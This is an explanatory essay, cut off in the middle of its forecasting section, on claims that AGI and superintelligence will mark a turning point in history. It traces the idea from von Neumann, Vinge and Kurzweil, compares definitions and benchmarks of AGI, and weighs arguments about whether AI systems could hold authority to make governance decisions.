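# AGI and Superintelligence as a Turning Point in History: What the Claim Means, Which Forecasts Support It, and How They Are Framed

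## The claim and where it came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, though definitions differ on which people and which tasks. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, which some writers expect to take days and others many years. AI company leaders and the journalists who report on them now commonly predict that AGI will arrive soon, that a takeoff to superintelligence will follow, and that history will divide into a before and an after.

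The prediction bundles four statements:

1. Someone will build a system with general understanding, able to take even the decisions that fall to heads of government.
2. That system, or its successors, will outperform people at everything.
3. Its arrival will change the course of history.
4. Forecasts place all this near.

People can hold some of these claims without the others. Someone may expect AGI within five years but expect economies and governments to absorb it, much as they absorbed electricity. Someone else may be sure that superintelligence would transform the world but think nobody can predict when. Evidence can also bear on one claim much more than another. For example, a high score on a law exam has some bearing on general understanding and almost none on whether history would change course.

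The combined claim is also less likely than any one of its parts. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a reader gives an 80% chance that someone builds AGI this century, an 80% chance that superintelligence follows if they do, and an 80% chance that history then changes course. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. A reader who thinks AGI alone would be enough to change history can drop the middle step. An earlier deadline can only lower the figure.

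### Von Neumann's remark and Vinge's essay

The turning point is most often called the "singularity", a term from mathematics. The first known use of the word in this sense is second-hand. John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped found game theory and worked on early electronic computers, died in 1957. In the obituary *John von Neumann*, his friend and fellow mathematician Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about how technology was progressing ever faster and changing human life. These changes seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form.

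In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point where a function has no limit. Near that point, the function's values come arbitrarily close to every number, so nobody can infer a value at the point from the function's behaviour nearby. The image suited von Neumann, whose way of thinking about the future Ulam described elsewhere in the obituary as "a sort of analytic continuation", the technique mathematicians use to extend a function beyond the region where they first defined it.

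The remark is weak evidence for anything, though. It is one sentence in Ulam's paraphrase, which dates neither the conversation nor the singularity. It concerns technology in general and does not mention intelligent machines. Ulam also gave a mixed account of von Neumann's forecasting. By that account, most of his guesses about the Second World War were remarkably accurate, but he then thought another calamity was extremely likely almost immediately, and it did not happen.

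Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, tied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* dates his first printed use of the idea to an opinion piece in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. Ten years later, he presented a fuller version at a symposium sponsored by NASA. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that "the human era" would end shortly after.

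The argument starts from computer hardware, which had improved at a steady rate for decades. If that continued, Vinge reasoned, greater-than-human intelligence would appear by one of several routes: a computer or large network that "wakes up", people joined closely to machines, or improved human biology. Progress would speed up once such an intelligence was driving it. The intelligence could also create a still more intelligent successor in less time than the last one took, and each successor could do the same. The statistician I. J. Good had described this loop in the 1960s. Vinge compared the change to evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such trials faster still would outpace humans roughly as humans outpace other animals.

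Vinge noted that his idea differed from von Neumann's, because von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential, and thought that without it technology would only bring a glut of riches that society never properly absorbed. Present-day versions of the claim share Vinge's emphasis on superhuman intelligence.

Vinge was also more careful about dates than his abstract suggests. A critic, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave fixed dates instead of a relative one: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He also described how he could be wrong. At a 1992 workshop, most participants had estimated that computers would match the raw power of a brain in ten to forty years, but a minority thought that single neurons might do far more computing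 than people generally believed. If they were right, the computers of the day could be short by a factor of ten billion. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, and the runaway would never begin. Vinge was firm, however, that if the singularity can happen, it will, because every advance in automation gives such an advantage to whoever has it that laws against it would only hand the lead to someone else.

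### Kurzweil's two dates

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for early work on text and speech recognition, gave the idea its best-known dates. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he expected the hardware and software for human-level AI by the end of the 2020s and put the singularity in 2045. He called human-level AI "just the precursor" to the singularity, which would come when machines redesigned themselves so fast that "unenhanced human intelligence" could no longer follow.

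For the hardware, Kurzweil estimated that 10 quadrillion (10<sup>16</sup>) calculations per second would do the work of a whole brain, though he acknowledged that some estimates were a hundred times lower. He expected that much computing to cost about $1,000 by 2020. For the software, he relied on brain scanning, whose resolution was doubling roughly every year. He thought it would yield working models of every brain region by the mid-2020s, and that engineers could copy the brain's methods from those models. His 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, counts large language models as encouraging steps towards general intelligence, but their developers built them by training them on huge amounts of text, not by scanning brains.

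Kurzweil chose 2045 because he projected that by then the machine intelligence created in a single year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a review by a group that studies AI forecasts, questions that threshold. A factor of a billion might serve as an upper limit, a level by which something disruptive should already have happened, but it does not explain why the mid-2040s would bring a profound break when the changes Kurzweil expected in the early 2030s would not.

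An exponential curve has a finite value at every date and the same shape everywhere, so the curve alone cannot identify any year as the turning point. The forecaster has to add a threshold. Kurzweil accepts the point about finite values in his 2024 book, where he says he does not expect rates of change to become infinite and calls "singularity" a metaphor for our inability to comprehend so large a change.

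That book still predicts that a machine will pass a strict Turing test by 2029, meaning that nobody can tell it from a person in a text conversation, and that the singularity will follow around 2045. Kurzweil first made the 2029 prediction in 1999. The trend behind these predictions has been slower than he expected. In 2005 he estimated that the power of information technologies per dollar doubled about once a year, which would multiply it by about 260,000 over eighteen years. His 2024 figure for computing over the same length of time is about 11,200, a doubling every sixteen months.

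Kurzweil's picture of the event also differs from Vinge's. He expects people to connect their brains to computers and extend their own minds "many millions-fold" by 2045, with AI as part of us rather than a rival. His schedule puts the singularity sixteen years after human-level AI. Vinge wrote of a much shorter period, asking what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the event.

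### The claim in 2026

For most of its history, this claim came from a few mathematicians, inventors and novelists, but the heads of the largest AI companies now make it. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026), in *Newsweek*, reported that Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast released on 6 December 2026 that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity". He gave no deadline, and he wanted limits on how far AI may surpass people, since AI we cannot understand may be harder to control. Sanders added that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold, and that many researchers doubt a fast takeoff is close because computing power, energy and the complexity of the real world limit it. In January, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had written that humanity was entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", in an essay that Axios' *Behind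 the Curtain* (2026) previewed.

In October 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he expected AGI in two to three years, by which he meant human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Around June, he had said three to five years, give or take one, and had compared the coming change to ten industrial revolutions at ten times the speed, according to a Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). Only part of the change in his estimate comes from the months that had passed, because the expected dates also moved earlier, from between mid-2029 and mid-2031 to between late 2028 and late 2029.

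OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", seven weeks before Hassabis put AGI two to three years off. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, took this as a claim that the model qualifies as AGI, but Brockman's own words were looser. Siegler (2026), in the sardonic column *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring success, "a mission concept or spiritual concept". The two companies are looking at much the same technology in the same autumn, so a good part of the gap between "now" and "in two to three years" must come from what each man means by AGI.

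People also disagree about the turning point, even when they use the word. In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman declared that "the takeoff has started" but expected it to feel manageable. He described exponential progress as one smooth curve that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". On this view, people living through the change might never notice a before and an after.

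All of these men lead or help lead companies that sell AI. Their statements show that the claim is now mainstream in the industry and the press, but are weaker evidence that it is true.

### What a forecast of a date consists of

A statement such as "AGI in three years" leaves out how sure the speaker is, whereas a probabilistic forecast gives the probability that the event will have happened by each date. Here is an invented example.

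| By the end of | Probability that AGI exists |
|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% |
| 2030 | 25% |
| 2034 | 50% |
| 2045 | 75% |
| 2100 | 90% |

The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, here 2034. The 25th and 75th percentiles are the dates by which that chance reaches 25% and 75%, here 2030 and 2045. The forecaster therefore sees a 50% chance that AGI comes between 2030 and 2045, a 25% chance that it comes earlier, and a 25% chance that it comes later or never.

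A median of 2034 means the forecaster gives AGI even odds of arriving by then, so its arrival in 2030 or 2045 would not show that the forecast was wrong. The 25th percentile, 2030, is four years before the median, while the 75th, 2045, is eleven years after it. Timelines often have this shape because AGI cannot arrive earlier than today but could be delayed for generations. A second forecaster with the same median but percentiles of 2032 and 2037 is much surer of the date, and probably gives AGI by 2028 a lower chance than the first forecaster's 10%. That 10% may matter more than the median to a government deciding what to prepare for now.

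When researchers survey a thousand people and report a median, they may mean the middle person's answer. The spread of answers then measures how much people disagree, not how unsure each person is.

By this standard the famous dates are incomplete. Vinge gave a range and said he would be surprised to miss it, which might mean a 5% chance of missing or a 25% chance. Hassabis gave a window without a probability, and Altman declined to make a confident prediction even about 2029. Kurzweil names single years, but he has also bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, under rules the two men wrote. If the stakes are equal and Kurzweil bet to win money, he must think the chance is better than even, so his median for that one milestone is 2029 or earlier.

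## AGI as general competence and broad comprehension

Kurzweil and Kapor could bet on the Turing test because they had written rules for deciding who won. There are no agreed rules of this kind for AGI. The published definitions all describe a machine with a broad range of abilities, but they differ widely in how capable it must be, so one system can meet some definitions and not others.

### Five definitions

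The term "AGI" first appeared in a paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud used it for AI that is at least as complex and fast as the human brain, can gather general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. His examples ranged from running a mine to planning a battle. Such systems did not have to copy the brain or be "conscious", as long as they could replace people, who get tired, make mistakes and resist being herded into senseless wars. In his account, these limits had slowed the Cold War arms race.

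In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that only matched people would not qualify. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses a similar definition but would include such a system. The charter does not define "most", which could mean most occupations, most tasks or most wages. Much paid work is also physical, so a literal reading might require robots.

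*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), replaced the single threshold for AGI with five levels. An "Emerging" AGI is equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. An "Expert" AGI reaches the 90th percentile and a "Virtuoso" AGI the 99th. The top level, defined as superintelligence, outperforms everyone. The comparison group for each task is adults with the relevant skill, such as people who are literate and fluent in English for English writing. Physical tasks do not count, but the system must be able to learn new skills and know when to ask for help.

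Morris and colleagues thought that "Competent AGI" came closest to what most people had meant by AGI, and that the definition in OpenAI's charter was closer to "Virtuoso". In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals as "Emerging". They did not say which tasks a test should include or what share a system must pass, only that the share would be very high and probably below 100%. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, proposed five levels of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports their criticism that the DeepMind scale has only two, "narrow" and "general".

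*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". Systems are given a numerical score on tasks adapted from those psychologists give people. The tasks follow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups mental abilities by which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Each of ten domains is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI.

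| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

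GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics but scored zero on storing memories. The memory tasks are ones office workers routinely do, such as recalling an address mentioned earlier that day or applying a format colleagues agreed on that week. Both models also scored zero on the part of the memory retrieval test that measures whether a system avoids making things up.

The total is a plain average, so strength in one domain can hide weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a severe deficit in one faculty usually impairs a person's functioning as a whole, and that a score for machines should reflect this. It varies an exponent *p* that controls how much weak domains drag down the result:

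AGI<sub>p</sub> = ((x<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + x<sub>10</sub><sup>p</sup>) / 10)<sup>1/p</sup>

Here each x is a domain score between 0 and 1. With *p* = 1, the formula gives GPT-5's ordinary average of 57%, and with *p* = 0.5 it gives 49%. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean (the tenth root of the ten scores' product), which is 0% for GPT-5 because one of its scores is zero. The choice of *p* greatly affects how far GPT-5 seems from AGI, but not whether a system has reached it, since 100% requires full marks in every domain.

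The strictest of the five definitions comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) largely replaces the word "AGI" with narrower milestones. One is "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI", or TED-AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Under the group's working test, the system must be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States if dropped into the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It need not do all these jobs at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them using half of the country's AI computing power.

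### Which people, which tasks, what cost, how much autonomy

Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions. Those choices largely determine whether a given system meets the definition.

| Definition | Which people | Which tasks | What cost | How much autonomy |
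|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud | People in general | Nearly all industrial and military work that needs intelligence | No limit given | Enough to replace a person |
| OpenAI's charter | "Humans" | Most economically valuable work | No limit given | High |
| "Competent AGI" (Morris and colleagues) | The median adult with the skill | Most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills | No limit given | Rated on a separate scale |
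| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Ten cognitive domains | No limit given | No separate requirement |
| TED-AI (AI Futures Project) | Top experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks | A capped share of US computing power | Enough to automate whole jobs |

A machine that met the "Competent AGI" standard would have more breadth than any person alive, even though the standard only requires median performance at each task. No one person matches the median surgeon at diagnosis, the median patent lawyer at drafting claims and the median translator at Mandarin. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* makes the same point about its own, higher threshold, which only a large group of top experts could meet by pooling their abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid setting a standard that no individual could meet by basing theirs on a single educated person. They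 warn that their score does not directly predict how much work AI will automate.

Most of the definitions leave out cost, although it would decide much of the economic effect. A system that drafts a contract as well as a good lawyer, but uses $50,000 of computing to do it, could count towards AGI under four of the five definitions and would change very few law firms. Surveys of AI researchers include cost in their definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Sarma and colleagues report that researchers' median date for HLMI is 69 years earlier than their median for the full automation of labour (FAOL).

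Only the charter explicitly mentions autonomy. Morris and colleagues rate it separately, on a scale from no AI, through AI as a tool, to AI as an independent agent, because people can choose to limit what a very capable system does on its own. For example, a hospital might have software that diagnoses better than its doctors and still require a doctor to sign every diagnosis.

METR, a group that tests what AI systems can do, also considers how long the work takes. METR's *AGI* uses the term for AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even on complex projects that last for months. A model might answer every question an engineer has in a day and still be unable to complete a bridge design.

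### An uneven system, worked through

Imagine a system with the following profile:

- On 95% of cognitive tasks, it does at least as well as the median adult with the skill. It can learn a new skill from instructions within a session.
- It forgets everything when the session ends.
- A typical paid project takes eighteen steps, and one mistake ruins the result. The system gets each step right 95% of the time.
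- A person has to choose its projects and check its work.

There is a good case for calling the system "Competent AGI", since it matches the median on nearly all tasks and can learn. Even with full marks in the other nine domains of the test from Hendrycks and colleagues, it would score 90% and fall short, because it gets nothing for storing long-term memories. It also does not meet the definition in OpenAI's charter. If its mistakes are independent, it completes 0.95<sup>18</sup>, or about 40%, of projects without an error, and it needs supervision throughout. It is far from TED-AI, and probably from Gubrud's definition too, because running a factory requires remembering what happened there the day before.

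A small improvement can bring the system closer to AGI under one definition but not the other. If it got each step right 99% of the time, it would complete 83% of projects and come much closer to meeting the charter's definition, but its Hendrycks score would stay at 90%. If its developers instead gave it a working long-term memory, it could score 100% and count as AGI on that test, yet still fail most of its clients' projects.

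Researchers call this unevenness "jagged" capability. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) concludes that there is no clear point at which AGI is reached, because the abilities associated with the term will not all arrive together. A forecast of the year AGI arrives therefore depends heavily on which weakness the forecaster expects developers to fix last.

### The systems of late 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that within ten days that month, AI systems also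 helped to separate major classes in algebraic complexity theory and to solve a series of combinatorial conjectures, some of them for a 16-year-old working from her laptop. These systems easily meet the "Virtuoso" standard, the 99th percentile, in at least some areas of mathematics. But they are well short of "highly autonomous", since people still set the research agenda, supply the initial strategies and make sense of the results, according to VentureBeat.

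Paid work is harder to judge. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time did so on 2.5% of projects. That is far below the charter's "most", but the result is more than a year old and models have improved a great deal since, so it does not show how systems from late 2026 would perform.

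A high score on the index would not show that a system met the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. The charter requires a system to outperform people, while the index also counts work that is only as good as theirs. The index is also limited to remote freelance work, which leaves out nurses, electricians and most managers. TED-AI is a stricter standard because it requires a system to automate 95% of remote jobs, and a job usually involves many projects as well as deciding which to take on.

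A system can also do excellent work at its best and still be unreliable. For example, if an assistant misreads one chart in seven, someone has to check every chart.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes a definition by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, that requires "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence." By that standard, a system that proves a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations must also be reliable at ordinary tasks. Morris and colleagues list five tests that Marcus proposed: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into symbolic form. The Riemann proof suggests that AI can now pass the last test, but the cooking test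 requires a robot.

The remaining definitions are no easier to apply. There is a strong case that today's models are "Competent AGI", but nobody has built the broad benchmark that Morris and colleagues had in mind. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on their levels of AGI, finds that existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. GPT-5's 57% on the Hendrycks test dates from 2025 and is a poor guide to how its successors would score.

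### Performance and understanding

All of these tests measure what a system does. Many people also expect a general intelligence to understand what it is doing, and some philosophers and linguists argue that no amount of good output can show that the system understands.

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle made the best-known argument that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding. He imagined himself locked in a room with an English rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and he matches the shapes, follows the rules and passes back good answers. To the people outside, someone in the room seems to know Chinese, but Searle does not understand a word. He argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, because it also manipulates symbols according to rules. He was arguing against "strong AI", the view that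 a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind", as quoted by Morris and colleagues.

The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, leave the room and do everything in his head, and still not understand Chinese. His critics think this only moves the system inside him. No experiment can settle the dispute, because both sides agree about the answers the room gives.

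In 2021, the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues made a related argument about language models, which they called "stochastic parrots". A language model learns which words tend to go together in a huge body of text and uses those patterns to form new sentences, with no access to what the words refer to. Readers expect fluent sentences to have a speaker's meaning behind them, so they supply one themselves. *AGI as Second Being* (2025) extends the argument from fluency to breadth. It argues that a system that covers many subjects can look general, but is "a shadow intelligence, parroting appearances" if it lacks the depth to generate ideas and hold them together.

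The main reply is that people show understanding by solving problems they have not met before. A student who has only memorised last year's answers fails when the teacher changes the questions. As Aguilera Briones describes, the AI researcher François Chollet used this idea to define intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at new tasks. By this definition, a high score on familiar tasks counts for little. Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles are easy for people and unlike anything in a model's training data. In 2025, the best competition entry solved 24% of a private set of these puzzles.

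The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, puts an agent in an unfamiliar environment where it must work out the goal without instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved OpenAI's record of the model's reasoning between requests. These scores can't be compared directly with the 24% because the benchmark versions differ too much. The model was the same in both tests but could carry over more from its earlier steps with the adapter, so the lower score probably reflects lost reasoning more than an inability to grasp new problems.

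This evidence counts heavily against the claim that language models only recombine what they have read. There was no proof of the Riemann hypothesis to copy, and a model that only recombined text should do badly in an environment it has never seen. A defender of the claim could answer that a large enough training set contains something similar to almost everything, and that human mathematicians supplied part of the strategy.

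Better performance does not answer Searle's argument, because he grants the machine perfect performance from the start. Morris and colleagues set his question aside, saying that there is no agreed way to test a machine for consciousness or similar states. That is probably reasonable for assessing the claim that AGI would change history. If a machine can run a company or design a weapon, the effects on everyone else are much the same whether or not it understands anything in Searle's sense. Understanding in the sense of transferring knowledge to new problems matters a great deal, because a system without that ability cannot safely make decisions in new situations.

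### Who says AGI has arrived

In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that models such as GPT-4 were already AGIs. They considered generality the key criterion, and these models could discuss a wide range of topics, work in several languages and learn tasks from a few examples. Morris and colleagues disagreed because they thought AGI requires skill as well as breadth, and a model that can write code or do mathematics but is not reliably correct is not skilled enough.

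The claim returned in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived". Brockman's "AGI era" remark at the launch was cautious, but in an interview he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society, which quotes both men, notes that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Both also have a commercial interest in the claim.

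Brockman told reporters at the launch that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger, as it had been in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. METR mentions a definition based on $100 billion in profits, which press reports attributed to the two companies. A profit threshold measures business performance, so a mediocre but popular product could reach it and a brilliant system that its developer never released could not. Siegler concluded that Brockman was treating AGI as a marketing term. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found less about AGI in the principles that OpenAI published this year than in its 2018 charter.

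Hassabis denies that AGI is here and still puts it two to three years away. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, calls Astra "proto-AGI". He accepts that it is a major advance in acting independently, using computers and learning quickly, but says the public evidence does not show robust human-level intelligence across real life, open-ended invention, or superiority at most economically valuable work. He also says schools should not wait for the argument to end, because a system can upset the assumptions behind education without meeting any definition of AGI.

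Aguilera Briones took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and tested it against the competing definitions of AGI. The claim held only under definitions based on performance alone. It failed under the DeepMind ladder, the Hendrycks test and Chollet's skill-learning approach, and he left the economic definitions undecided for lack of evidence that AI was replacing labour. His evidence came from 2024 and 2025, and newer results could change some of these verdicts. Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 weaken the objection based on learning new skills, but they have little bearing on whether AI is replacing labour.

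A shared definition would narrow the disagreement but not end it. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines even when they agree on what AGI means. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments stop waiting for AGI and watch for three abilities: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology, and AI research that runs without people. A system with any one of these could threaten national security and still not count as AGI because it cannot fold clothes or drive a car.

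## What it would take for AI to make governance-level decisions

The common definitions of AGI refer to jobs, tasks or mental abilities, and none mentions governing. But in the boldest versions of the turning-point claim, AI makes the decisions that now fall to presidents, finance ministers and chief executives. These decisions set goals, trade off competing interests and bind other people, all under uncertainty.

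Some definitions of AGI implicitly include governing. The Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Prime ministers do mostly non-physical work, so the definition, read literally, covers their job. But a system could handle 90% of a prime minister's tasks, such as reading briefs, drafting speeches and answering letters, and still fail at the few decisions that matter most.

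The percentile is also hard to apply to governing. A tester can rank translators by comparing their translations, but can't rank prime ministers this way, because each governs a different country at a different time and voters disagree about what a good result would be. Governing also requires authority, which is not a skill. A president's signature turns a bill into law because she holds the office, and the signature of someone with identical judgement would have no effect. The definitions therefore imply that AGI could do most of the thinking behind a governing decision, but they leave open whether it would have any right to make one.

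### Closing the schools

Suppose a new respiratory virus is spreading through a country of ten million people, and the prime minister has to decide whether to close the schools for six weeks. Her decision has five parts.

She has to grasp the situation. Epidemiologists can tell her how fast the virus spreads among children, education officials know which pupils have no computer at home, and lawyers know what the public health act allows. Someone also has to notice how these facts interact. If the schools close, many nurses will stay at home with their own children in the same week the wards fill up. An AI system with broad knowledge should be good at spotting such connections if somebody has written the facts down, but it may not know things that nobody has recorded, such as that the head of the teachers' union is bluffing.

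She has to predict what each option would do. Her advisers estimate that closing the schools would prevent 2,000 deaths, but the true figure could be anywhere from 200 to 6,000. With 1.5 million pupils, a six-week closure would mean 9 million lost pupil-weeks of schooling. That is 4,500 pupil-weeks for each death prevented on the central estimate, 45,000 if the closure prevents only 200 deaths, and 1,500 if it prevents 6,000.

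She has to weigh conflicting interests. A better forecast could narrow the range, but no forecast can settle whether one life is worth 4,500 weeks of schooling. In this epidemic, most of the people saved would be old, while the losses would fall on children, especially poor ones, and on parents who cannot work from home.

She has to commit headteachers to closing their schools and parents to keeping their children apart. If parents think the order is unfair and let their children meet in each other's houses, pupils will miss just as much school, but the closure will save far fewer lives. The forecast therefore depends partly on who gives the order and whether people accept it.

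Finally, she has to answer for the result. An inquiry will examine why she acted, newspapers will compare her with a neighbour who kept schools open, and voters can remove her. She knows this on the Sunday evening, and it affects how carefully she decides.

### Ability, delegation and authority

Discussions of AI in government often conflate the ability to decide well, the delegation of decisions, and the legitimate authority to make them. Any of these can exist without the others. A retired epidemiologist might judge better than the prime minister whether to close schools, but she has no authority to close them, while an elected prime minister has that authority even when their judgment is poor. Governments have also delegated decisions to systems that lacked both ability and authority. Australia's Robodebt scheme, from the 2010s, calculated welfare debts automatically by spreading people's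 annual income evenly over the year. The government pursued hundreds of thousands of people for these debts, many of whom owed nothing, and later conceded that the method was unlawful.

The argument that competence confers authority is at least as old as Plato, who wanted philosophers to rule. The philosopher David Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, broke it into three steps:

1. Some political decisions are better than others, by a standard that does not depend on who makes them.
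2. Some people know better than others which decisions those are.
3. Those who know better should therefore have authority over the rest.

Plato's argument that experts should rule can also be made for AI systems. That version is in some ways stronger than Plato's, because software has no relatives to favour and contests can measure its judgement. Human experts have a poor record of judgement. As Harford (2026) recalls in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly credentialed analysts often disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. An AI system with a long public record of accurate forecasts would have a better claim to expertise than most of those analysts had.

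Estlund accepts the first two steps and rejects the third. Knowing better does not entitle someone to take charge, just as a passenger who knows a better route is not entitled to grab the wheel. In his view, authority over other people needs a justification that is acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. Even if an AI company showed that its model beat every minister on every test, a citizen could still reasonably object to the choice of tests.

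This objection from consent does not rule out all AI decisions. Parliaments already give binding powers to unelected experts, such as the central bankers who set interest rates. Citizens can accept this because their representatives defined the bank's task and can change the law. A parliament could give powers to an AI system on the same terms. The system's authority would then come from parliament, and its competence would only be a reason for parliament to choose it.

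Accountability is harder to arrange. *The Threat of Algocracy*, by the legal philosopher John Danaher (2016), uses "algocracy" to mean government in which algorithms structure and constrain decisions. He worried that people cannot take part in decisions, or contest them, when no human can follow the reasoning. Requiring an official to approve each decision helps little if she can't follow the reasoning either and has little time for each one. Seth Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024) argues that good results are not enough to justify power. In his view, whoever holds power must also have the authority to use it and follow proper procedures, and the people subject to it must be able to check both.

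Ministers are opaque too. Their stated reasons are often rationalisations, whereas a computer system can keep a full log. But a log does not help with sanctions. An inquiry can end a minister's career and warn other ministers. Shutting down a model has no comparable effect, so responsibility has to fall on the people who built or deployed it, who may be able to say truthfully that they did not foresee what it would decide.

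Disagreement about values is a problem for the first step of the argument. One prime minister might accept the loss of 4,500 pupil-weeks of schooling per life saved and another might refuse, without either making a factual mistake. A system that decides how much schooling to give up per life takes a side in that disagreement. Parliament could set the figure in advance, but parliaments rarely do, and a figure for school closures would not help with a later decision about care homes.

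Some philosophers, including Richard Arneson, judge a form of government by its results. On that view, if AI decisions would save tens of thousands more lives than ministers' decisions, keeping ministers in charge would be hard to defend. Supporters of AI rule would still need evidence that its decisions were better, over many cases and by standards that people with different values share. So far, researchers have tested only some parts of governing, and the evidence is strongest for prediction.

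### Forecasting

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). The contest was close on 20 August, when the leading bot had 661 points, the best human had 621, and bots held five of the top ten places (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with a company that makes AI forecasters, had written that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions.

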